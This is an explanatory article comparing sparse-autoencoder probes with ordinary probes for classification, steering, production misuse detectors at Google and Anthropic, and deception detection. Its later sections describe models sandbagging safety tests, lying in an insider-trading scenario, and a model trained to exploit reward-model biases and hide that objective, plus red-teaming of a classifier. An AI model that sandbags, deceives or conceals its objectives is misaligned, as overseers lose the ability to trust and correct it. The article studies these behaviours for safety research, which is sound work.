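The procedure chose SAE probes fairly often in the harder conditions, for up to 40 tasks at some settings. With very few examples, this happened because several methods had perfect validation scores and the team broke ties in favour of the SAE. The results on Llama were similar for the first three conditions, apart from a few tasks where SAE probes did noticeably better. The team didn't repeat the shifted tests on Llama.

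Those shifted tests most closely match the out-of-distribution part of DeepMind's experiment. Two used existing "extreme" versions of a grammar task and a question-answering task. Three changed the language of the text, and three altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. A sparse probe again did not show the robustness people had hoped for.

### Would removing bad latents help?

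Because people can read descriptions of latents, they can also inspect a failing SAE probe and delete the latents that look irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues tried automating this on three shifted tasks where the SAE probe did badly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe the top eight latents for each task and OpenAI's o1 rank the descriptions by relevance, with spurious ones last. They then built probes from only the highest-ranked latents.

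Cutting eight latents down to one raised out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 on a task about the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 on the question-answering task. On the third task, which asks whether a historical figure was a politician, pruning lowered it by 0.077. (The paper's main text has "increases" at this point, but its appendix describes pruning as a failure on this task, which also fits the team's conclusion that the task needs all eight latents.)

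Even where pruning helped, it recovered only a small part of the performance the probes had lost on the shifted data, so spurious latents were probably not the main problem. The living-room task shows a different problem. Its best latent, which o1 correctly ranked first for relevance, had an AUROC of about 0.99 on ordinary test prompts but 0.64 on prompts translated into French. The team translated "living room" into 15 languages and found that the latent fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. "Mentions of living rooms" fairly described the texts people had seen it fire on, but the latent represented something much closer to an English phrase than to the concept.

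The descriptions did not reliably predict which latents would transfer either. The latent that o1 ranked last, described as about laboratory equipment, had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French prompts, at 0.65. The team suspects that either the description was poor or the test set has a quirk.

### Finding flaws in the datasets

SAEs looked more promising as a way to inspect data. One task used CoLA, a collection of sentences that linguists had labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single latent predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.76 and seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. When the team read the sentences where the latent and the labels disagreed, many of the labels looked wrong. For instance, CoLA labels "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical.

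To check, they had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences. The majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. Some of that disagreement is presumably model error, since a similar check with native speakers had found only 13%. Still, the latent had led them to a real flaw in a dataset that people had used for years.

The team then looked at the sentences labeled "grammatical" that an ordinary logistic regression most confidently classified as ungrammatical. Most of these were ungrammatical too, and the tobacco sentence was again near the top of the list.

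The latent did keep one apparent advantage. On the sentences where the majority vote contradicted CoLA, it was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. But all three had about the same accuracy on the corrected labels overall, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences that CoLA had labelled correctly. A classifier trained closely on faulty labels learns some of the errors. A single latent has little capacity to learn them, which could make it useful to someone who already suspects that the labels are bad.

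Another task is to classify whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. One latent had an AUROC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops. It worked because the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The team again made the same discovery with the ordinary probe. They ran it over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and found that the tokens with the highest average scores were mostly punctuation.

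The latent's automated description, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", would have been a poor guide to this flaw on its own, so someone had to look at where the latent fired. Descriptions were also wrong for some latents that worked very well. The best latent for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another latent, described as being about mathematical and programming notation, scored about 0.99 on three news-topic tasks, apparently by tracking text length.

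So ordinary probes could find the same flaws, but SAEs made some of the work easier. Descriptions and example texts for many latents were already on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing them. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that a dense probe's top-scoring tokens show only its most important pattern, while an SAE probe can show several separately. If the full stops had been the third most important cue in the human-or-AI task, looking at the dense probe's top tokens might well have missed them.

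### Reading more than the last token

Earlier, in October 2024, Bricken and others at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines at detecting text about bioweapons. They used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. Max-pooling makes sense for latents because a single strong mention of a topic may be enough to identify it.

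When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled their latents in the same way, SAE probes beat the baseline on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%, though the baseline still used only the last token. Anthropic had max-pooled its baseline too, but this doesn't help much because the individual entries of an activation have no particular meaning, so their maximum values don't either.

A fairer baseline learns which tokens to read. Kantamneni and colleagues trained one vector $q$ to give each token a share of attention and another vector $v$ to score it:

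$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}.$$

On recognising places in Manhattan, the AUROC rose from 0.780 for the last-token probe to 0.872 for this one. Once either probe could be selected as a baseline, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%. The paper's text mentions 60 datasets, but its results list 46, and the three percentages match only 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

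Kantamneni and colleagues reported that early results in their own work repeatedly favoured SAEs, until a better baseline removed most or all of the advantage. They thought the main lesson was to put as much effort into the baseline as into the new method.

Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets when the probes pooled across tokens, used every latent, and recorded only whether each latent exceeded a threshold. Their baseline used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that thresholding made their own pooled probes worse, but those probes used 128 latents rather than all of them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cautions against attributing the disagreement to pooling alone, because the two studies also differ in their latents, classifiers and baselines.

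### Newer SAEs on the same tasks

Newer SAE designs did little to close the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues tested, on Gemma 2 2B, eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Tests in 2026 gave similar results. *Shaped SAEs* introduced a new design that clearly beat older SAEs on the probing tasks in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, but improved only marginally on the 113 datasets. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trained new SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and tested them on four text classification tasks. Probes on 20 selected latents averaged about 80% accuracy, compared with about 86% for probes on the full activation. Probes on 20 randomly chosen latents averaged under 50%, so the selected latents contained a good deal of relevant information.

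Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the tests in SAEBench, which by then included a version of the 113-task suite, and found that suite the most reliable of the six. Repeating the test on the same SAE with five latents changed the average accuracy by only about 0.002. The suite could distinguish very different designs but had trouble with small variations on one design. With 16 latents, the best of four such variants changed each time Chanin retrained them. The suite could therefore have missed small improvements, but it should have detected a new design that made SAE probes clearly better than dense ones.

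### Changing behaviour: unlearning and AxBench

Researchers also use latents to change what a model does. Probe comparison results don't necessarily apply to this use, since a direction that is good for recognising a concept may be bad for producing it.

An early test concerned unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested two small Gemma models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the options. They picked latents that fired often on hazardous text and rarely on Wikipedia text, and set each one to a negative value whenever it fired.

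Setting a latent to zero had almost no effect. In one example, the model still gave the right answer with more than 99% probability, while setting the latent to about -20 made it give a particular wrong answer with equally high probability. To remove more knowledge, Farrell and colleagues had to change 10 or 20 latents at once, and the side effects grew. Compared with an existing method that retrains part of the model, the SAE method removed a similar amount of knowledge and disturbed predictions on ordinary web text less, but it did more damage on unrelated questions. They concluded that either SAEs or the way people intervene on them would have to improve substantially. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) are among the papers that have continued work on the idea.

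*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison that tests both detection and steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations). It uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Like the 113 tasks, it starts from concepts someone has already named. The names come from Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept has a latent that supposedly represents it.

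For each concept, a language model wrote 72 training texts that contained it, and another 72 texts served as negative examples. The detection tests added difficult negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. For steering, the model answered ten ordinary instructions while each method tried to work the concept into the answer. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($r$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

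$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent answer that follows the instruction perfectly but mentions the concept only awkwardly gets 1.5. A stronger push puts more of the concept into the answer, at least up to a point, but makes the model follow the instruction less well. Wu and colleagues therefore tried 14 strengths, chose the best one for each concept on half the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

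| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask the model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT: train small edits to the activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA: train a small set of extra weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1: train one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
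| SAE latent chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

These are averages over the two models and four layers. SAEs lost badly on both counts, but the two SAE rows show that the losses have different causes. Using the 144 labelled examples to choose the latent, instead of relying on its description, closed about nine tenths of the detection gap between the SAE and the difference of means. So the dictionary usually contained a latent that could detect the concept, but the description had led to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues accept that automated interpretation explains at least part of the poor result, because its descriptions tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract patterns.

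Detection on AxBench may also be rather easy. A classifier that only counted words, without looking at activations at all, scored 0.914.

Better detection did not lead to better steering. The latents chosen with labels steered slightly worse than the others, and linear probes, which were among the best detectors, steered worse than either kind of SAE latent. This is probably because a probe's weights are fitted to separate two sets of texts, so they include corrections for irrelevant patterns, and there is no reason to expect that adding those corrections to an activation will produce the concept. SAEs still steered worse than prompting, training and a difference of means.

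### Choosing latents by what they do

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that AxBench had used the wrong latents. People usually describe a latent by the texts that activate it, but a latent that responds to a concept in the input need not promote that concept in the output. One latent in an early layer activated on the word "primary", but strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Steering with a latent in a later layer that promoted the word "hair" could produce a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

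Their method measures this effect directly. It first uses a latent's decoder direction to list the 20 tokens the latent should promote. It then runs the model on a neutral opening ("In my experience,") with and without a strong push on the latent, and computes

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{with}} - P_{\text{without}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

where $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token on the list, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. For tokens near the top the bracket is almost 1, so the score is roughly the increase in that token's probability. It needs no labelled examples.

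Keeping only latents with a score of at least 0.1 gave these results on Gemma 2 9B:

| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, unfiltered, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, filtered by output score | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
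| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it came from using different instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before any filtering. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, filtering closed about a third of the gap to prompting at layer 20 and an eighth at layer 31. These fractions are approximate because the team didn't rerun prompting with the new judge. The paper also reports that SAEs reach 90.7% of the best comparable method's score at layer 20. That figure matches a comparison with LoRA, but it would be about 87% compared with ReFT-r1.

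A more basic problem is that the filter discards concepts. In a sample from all layers, a threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents. The filtered average therefore covers only the concepts that SAEs can steer towards, while the average for prompting covers all of them. Filtering is fine for someone who wants to know which latents work as controls, but it doesn't help someone who needs a particular concept whose latent was discarded.

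In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the latents' descriptions instead. They matched latents to tags from Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum. On several forums, steering with these latents came close to Wu and colleagues' LoRA score, though it stayed below prompting. Random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions scored about as badly as in AxBench, so the improvement isn't due to a more lenient judge. Some of it may be due to simpler concepts, because prompting also improved with the new labels. Also selecting latents by Arad and colleagues' output score helped only modestly.

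Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend the method for products. They regard steering with latents as a controlled way of damaging a model, useful mainly for checking that a latent does what its label describes. People may still be able to choose latents better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores didn't work best, partly because an SAE can split one concept among several similar latents.

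The baselines have also improved. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) retrained LoRA on 500 AxBench concepts with Gemma 2 2B, choosing the learning rate more carefully. LoRA then scored 0.914 with the benchmark's original judge model, compared with about 0.64 for LoRA and 0.7 for prompting on Gemma 2 2B in the original AxBench paper. The LoRA score that SAE steering nearly matched in 2026 was therefore probably well below what LoRA can achieve.

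## Probes and autoencoders as working safety detectors

Besides scoring well on benchmarks, a working detector must use very little computation per token, because it has to check every conversation. It must also rarely interrupt ordinary users and cope with inputs that weren't in its training data. Several AI companies have published results from detectors they built or tested with these demands in mind.

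### Early classifiers for biology misuse

The Anthropic study that had slightly favoured SAEs at detecting text about bioweapons was *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described it as preliminary. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The test sets included several other synthetic collections and one written by people.

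The advantage depended on max-pooling. With it, classifiers on SAE latents beat classifiers on raw activations on every synthetic test set. On the human-written prompts, raw activations did slightly better, and reading only the last token worked better than max-pooling. This exception is worrying because the detector is meant for human users. The team suspected overfitting, because max-pooling gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active latents per prompt.

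The SAE did best on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted to other text formats, where its classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one using raw activations. The team had trained this SAE on a mixture that was 90% biology text.

They also trained a classifier on the residual, the part of each activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the SAE had captured everything relevant to bioweapons, the residual should have been nearly useless, but this classifier worked about as well as those trained on the latents or the full activation, possibly because the L1 penalty makes latents too small and leaves a remnant of each concept in the residual. A classifier can still use that remnant by giving it a larger weight.

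Bricken and colleagues concluded that raw activations were a strong baseline and might be preferable when performance matters more than being able to interpret the classifier's inputs.

### When SAE probes came out ahead

OpenAI got a similar result on GPT-4o. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested detectors for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on 1,000 max-pooled SAE latents generally beat a linear probe on the last token, though not on film reviews when training examples were scarce. Max-pooling the raw activations didn't help. But they didn't compare against a probe that learns which tokens to use, and such a probe had removed much of the SAE advantage in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments.

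Another method, "prompted probing", needed fewer labels than either. It adds a question to the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and trains a linear probe on the activation at the end. It also generalised better than SAE probes, but it requires running the model on the text a second time. Tillman and Mossing therefore recommended SAE probes only when the compute for that second run is unavailable and training an SAE is feasible.

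SAE probes transferred worse than ordinary last-token probes in two of four tests on shifted data. They did poorly when trained on English and tested on other languages, the opposite of what Anthropic had found with its translated prompts. Transfer across languages may depend on whether the dictionary contains latents that respond to a concept in any language. Kantamneni and colleagues' "living room" latent, for example, did not respond to the French phrase.

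The strongest case for SAE probes comes from a product that the interpretability company Goodfire worked on in 2025 with Rakuten, a Japanese technology group. Rakuten wanted to filter personal information out of messages to its AI agents. According to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, the team could not train on real messages for privacy reasons, so it trained on synthetic messages and tested on real ones. This is a good test of generalisation because the difference between the training and test messages came from a practical constraint rather than an experimenter's design.

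The team ran Llama 3.1 8B alongside Rakuten's main model, only for its activations, and classified each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. The main measure was recall, the share of personal details that the detector finds. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, which had higher recall than the probes on raw activations and lost less recall when moved from synthetic to real messages.

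The choice of baselines leaves some doubt about why the SAE probes did better. Goodfire tried logistic regression but reported results for other classifiers. These were random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, and attention probes, which learn which tokens to weight. A decision tree splits on one number at a time. This works well for SAE latents, which ideally each represent one concept, but poorly for raw activations, where a concept is spread across thousands of entries. In the biology study, trees on latents outperformed trees on raw activations, but logistic regression did better than either. An ordinary linear probe might therefore have transferred to Rakuten's real messages better than XGBoost did.

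The attention probe results partly answer this objection, since those probes don't depend on single entries and still did worse. However, an attention probe that took SAE latents as input also did worse than the random forest on latents, so the type of classifier mattered as well as its input.

Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, for the same task. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe when predictions had to mark an item's exact boundaries, and beat it when covering half the item was enough. Goodfire's argument for probes is that a customer can add a new category cheaply without disturbing the existing ones.

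Goodfire was surprised that the SAE probes outperformed raw-activation probes, and suggests several reasons. The gap between synthetic and real messages may be unusually large, many messages were in Japanese, and the dictionary was fairly small (32,768 latents). On English-only synthetic data, raw-activation probes did better. The result is good evidence that SAE probes can generalise better on a real task, but it doesn't show that they usually will.

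### Production probes for Gemini and Claude

Google DeepMind's production detector for Gemini uses probes on raw activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect when users asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because legitimate security work involves very similar requests.

The main problem was prompt length. Most of the probes were trained on short prompts, then tested on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of computer code.

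| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe in short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked in words | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

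Averaging a probe's token scores fails on very long prompts because the other tokens outweigh the harmful request. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request score +5 each and 900,000 other tokens score -1 each. The average is about -0.999, almost the same as the -1 it would be without the request. Taking the highest score instead causes false positives, because a very long harmless prompt gives the probe hundreds of thousands of chances to score a token too high.

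The design the team selected works on windows of ten tokens. For each window ending at token $t$ it computes

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is the attention it gets, and then takes the highest window. A request now has to stand out only from its immediate surroundings, while neighbouring tokens can dilute a stray high score. Each activation first passes through a small neural network, so this probe is no longer linear.

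Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but it required 22 times the resources of training on short prompts. Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly, tried about 2,500 designs and produced a probe with an error of 2.53%.

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a low figure can hide a lot of misses. When an attack developed over several turns of conversation, the selected probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%. Kramár and colleagues describe their best probes as comparable to Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. (They also say that a variant of the selected probe beat every language model, but their results put it at 2.50%, behind both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

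In the best arrangement, the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Flash. This had a lower error than either method alone, although the error bars were wide. Google used these findings when it put probes into its user-facing Gemini products.

Anthropic built a similar system. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they monitored. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then built a linear probe into a system for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model is writing. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller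 Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the final score weights the probe and the classifier about equally.

The probe has to judge an exchange before it is finished, but each training label describes the exchange as a whole. A harmful exchange may begin with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly scoring that paragraph as harmless. The team therefore averaged scores over 16 tokens and gave the loss at each position $t$ the weight

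$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. A position that scores 3 counts about 150 times as much as one that scores -2. Training thus concentrates on the places where the probe already suspects harm, and it heavily penalises confident false alarms. Leaving out either change made the probe worse, as did reading fewer layers.

The team ran the system on real traffic for a month, starting in December 2025, to measure how often it would intervene. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the probe escalated roughly 110 exchanges for each one the system would have refused. That rate is acceptable for a first filter because escalation alone doesn't block the user. The probe's errors also overlapped less with the separate classifier's errors than two separate classifiers' errors did with each other,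 which helps explain why combining the probe and classifier worked.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious vulnerability, but no single method that worked on all the target questions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation required, down from 23.7% for the first version.

Neither the Gemini system nor the Claude system uses SAE latents, and neither paper tested them as an alternative, so the papers don't show that SAEs would have failed. But a method that needs more compute would have to improve on their strong results to justify its use.

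### What each method costs

Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. For the same reason, Goodfire's SAE probe was 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, at comparable accuracy, but a probe on raw activations would save about as much.

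Training an SAE takes far more data than training a probe, and involves far more parameters. Tillman and Mossing trained their SAE, which has about 512,000 latents, on 136 billion tokens and then another 7.7 billion tokens of chat, while their probes needed at most several thousand labelled examples. For Gemma 2 9B, a dense probe has 3,585 parameters, while an SAE with 131,072 latents has about 940 million. Smith and colleagues say training an SAE takes a lot of compute up front, and suggest looking for ways to use less, even if the SAEs end up somewhat worse.

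One SAE can serve many detectors, and pretrained SAEs can be downloaded for some models. Running an SAE can also take little compute, because many designs let a detector compute only the latents it uses. A probe on 1,000 latents takes on the order of a thousand times as much compute as a dense probe, but still very little compared with the model itself. Training an SAE just for one detector is hard to justify without a clear gain in accuracy. It makes more sense if people will also use the SAE to debug data or investigate a model.

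Labels are often the larger expense for probes. Experts had to select and label many of the cyberattack prompts for Gemini. Money alone won't produce good labels for some of the behaviour safety researchers care about most.

### Probes for deception

In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tried to detect strategic deception with linear probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and builds on it. The training data are simple statements of fact, each used twice as the model's response, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Both responses begin with the same words, such as "The blue whale is the...", and the probe isn't trained on the last five tokens, where the statement turns out true or false. It therefore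 has to learn what difference the instruction makes inside the model.

Apollo then tested the probe on much more elaborate situations. In one, a model acting as a trading agent had used inside information and had to report to its manager. In another, a model deliberately did badly on a safety test (known as sandbagging). The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 in such situations. Apollo also tried SAE probes, and Goodfire cites the results as evidence that SAE probes generalise less well.

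Later tests have been much less encouraging. Natarajan and colleagues tested a probe on Gemma 2 9B using Apollo's default instructions and got a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. The probe scored 0.984 on a dataset where the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie, but only 0.518 on sandbagging. It scored 0.374 on a dataset where the model is pressured to deny facts it has learned, which is worse than guessing because the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones.

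Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So the activations contained the information, but the probe trained on simple facts had learned a direction that didn't carry over. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained about 71% of the variation in performance. The best single wording raised the mean only to 0.721, and choosing the best wording for each dataset with hindsight raised it to 0.797. The team advises deciding which kind of deception matters and building a probe for that.

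Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then split the training activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A language model described each component from the texts that scored highest and lowest on it, and rated how well the component was likely to generalise. A new probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components raised the score on the harder insider-trading dataset from 0.706 to 0.881, but raised the sandbagging score only from 0.606 to 0.662.

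This is close to the test Marks had proposed, in which someone reads a classifier's possible inputs and decides which ones it may use. It supports his view that interpretability can help when the training data are misleading. But the readable inputs came from a much older method than an SAE, one that takes much less compute.

### Why good labels for deception are scarce

Even a high score on these datasets may be weak evidence that a detector works. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To label a response as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

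Some apparently deceptive behaviour may be a learned reflex. For example, researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The answers mislead Alice, but the model may just be responding to her name, without any plan to change what she believes. A detector that works on this model might miss a model that does have such a plan.

Role-play is another problem. In one example from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent guarding a secure facility, and the US president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When the team asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading test also gives the model a character to play, so Apollo's probe may partly have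 detected a model playing a dishonest character.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. The team told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini had accepted the claim, its false statements about itself were mistakes, and labelling them as lies would train a probe to detect something other than lying.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. Researchers could look for any statement the model knows to be false, whatever its motive, but they would still need to know what it believes. They could take labels from the model's written reasoning, which is sound for current models. But those labels would count deception as honest whenever it didn't appear in the reasoning, and a probe trained on them might detect only what someone could already find by reading the text. Researchers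 could also train a false belief into a model, but they might not know whether the model really held it. Agents offer better evidence because their actions can contradict their words, though their behaviour often has several plausible explanations.

Finally, a probe trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. The team doesn't rule this out, but nobody can check without trustworthy examples of strategic deception.

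SAEs don't remove the need for labelled examples. Someone could pick a latent described as "deception" without any, but in AxBench, descriptions often led to the wrong latent. To find out whether the latent fires when a model is deceiving someone or only when it is writing about liars, they would need the same labels that the probe lacked.

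## Searching for a hidden objective in a trained model

Someone auditing an unfamiliar model may not know what to look for, because the model might have an objective that shows up only occasionally. The auditor then can't start with a probe, so this is where SAEs should be most likely to help.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues hid an objective in a model and had teams of auditors look for it, and researchers at OpenAI tried to explain why training a model on bad advice in one narrow area made it malicious in general. In investigations like these, an auditor might use an SAE to come up with the right hypothesis, to help confirm it, or to find something that other methods would have missed. Success at one doesn't imply success at the others. Suggested hypotheses can be useful even if most of them are wrong, since the auditor can check them. Confirming one requires a test that it could fail, and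 showing that other methods would have missed something means trying those methods too.

### How the researchers planted the objective

Developers often train chat models using a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people will like. Reward models make mistakes, and a chat model can learn to exploit them in ways that are bad for the user. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit these mistakes deliberately, which they called reward model sycophancy, and to hide that it was doing so.

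Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the original training and repeat most of it on Llama 3.3 70B. The first stage trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or give a country's population in brackets. In the second, the original team trained it to act on these biases, first with example responses and then with reinforcement learning. The last stage trained it to resist attempts to make it confess. Concealment also fitted the objective, because one supposed bias was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that training flaws might affect a model's behaviour.

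Both teams left five biases out of the second stage. The Llama model exploited those five as well, although its training had only included descriptions of them. This suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of separate habits, which an auditor would still have to identify after finding one odd habit.

### Who found it, and how

Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Their methods included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data, and notes that the team without access to the data failed. This pattern suggests that access to the data helped, but four teams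 are too few to separate its effect from differences in skill.

Some of the teams used SAEs to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data. The replication shows how such a search can work:

1. The auditor records the latents at the token that introduces the assistant's reply. The model hasn't written anything yet, but its activation there may contain information about how it is going to answer.
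2. They add up each latent's values over many prompts and keep the strongest. Sheshadri and colleagues kept 20.
3. They look at where else each latent fires. Latent 30277 fired when the model cited populations, added unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. These habits have nothing obvious in common, so a shared latent suggests a shared cause.
4. They look for the latent in the training documents. This one fired on descriptions of the biases and on mentions of an Oxford study that supposedly discovered them.
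5. They test the resulting hypothesis by talking to the model.

Steps 1 to 4 only produce a hypothesis. In an example from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent playing the same game used an SAE to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this just by talking to the model.

The replication is weaker evidence than these steps make it look. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the hidden objective, and they chose the latent using prompts from the model's own training data. In the original Llama model, the same latent fires mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, so an auditor relying on a general description of it might well have skipped it. The team did not run its own auditing game and is unsure whether the latent would have helped anyone find the objective.

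### Searching the training data directly

Semantic search finds texts close in meaning to a query, even if they use different words. It usually converts the query and each text into vectors and compares them. An auditor who notices that a model keeps putting chocolate in recipes could search its training data for that habit, without using the model's activations. In this game, the search might find a document explaining that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

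Marks and colleagues tested this baseline in section 5.4 of their paper, and Marks later called it a good one. He thought strong baselines like this should persuade people that the SAE's achievement is less impressive than it seemed, and that interpretability beats other methods on fewer tasks than they had thought. Here he gave almost all the weight to the second conclusion, because he had learned that people can understand training data without interpretability more easily than he had realised. The game shows that SAEs can point blind auditors toward a hidden objective, which is a real success but a smaller one than finding objectives other methods would miss.

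The game was also unusually favourable to semantic search, because the researchers had planted the objective using training documents that described it. A model might instead learn to exploit a reward model through reinforcement learning alone, in which case there would be no such document to find.

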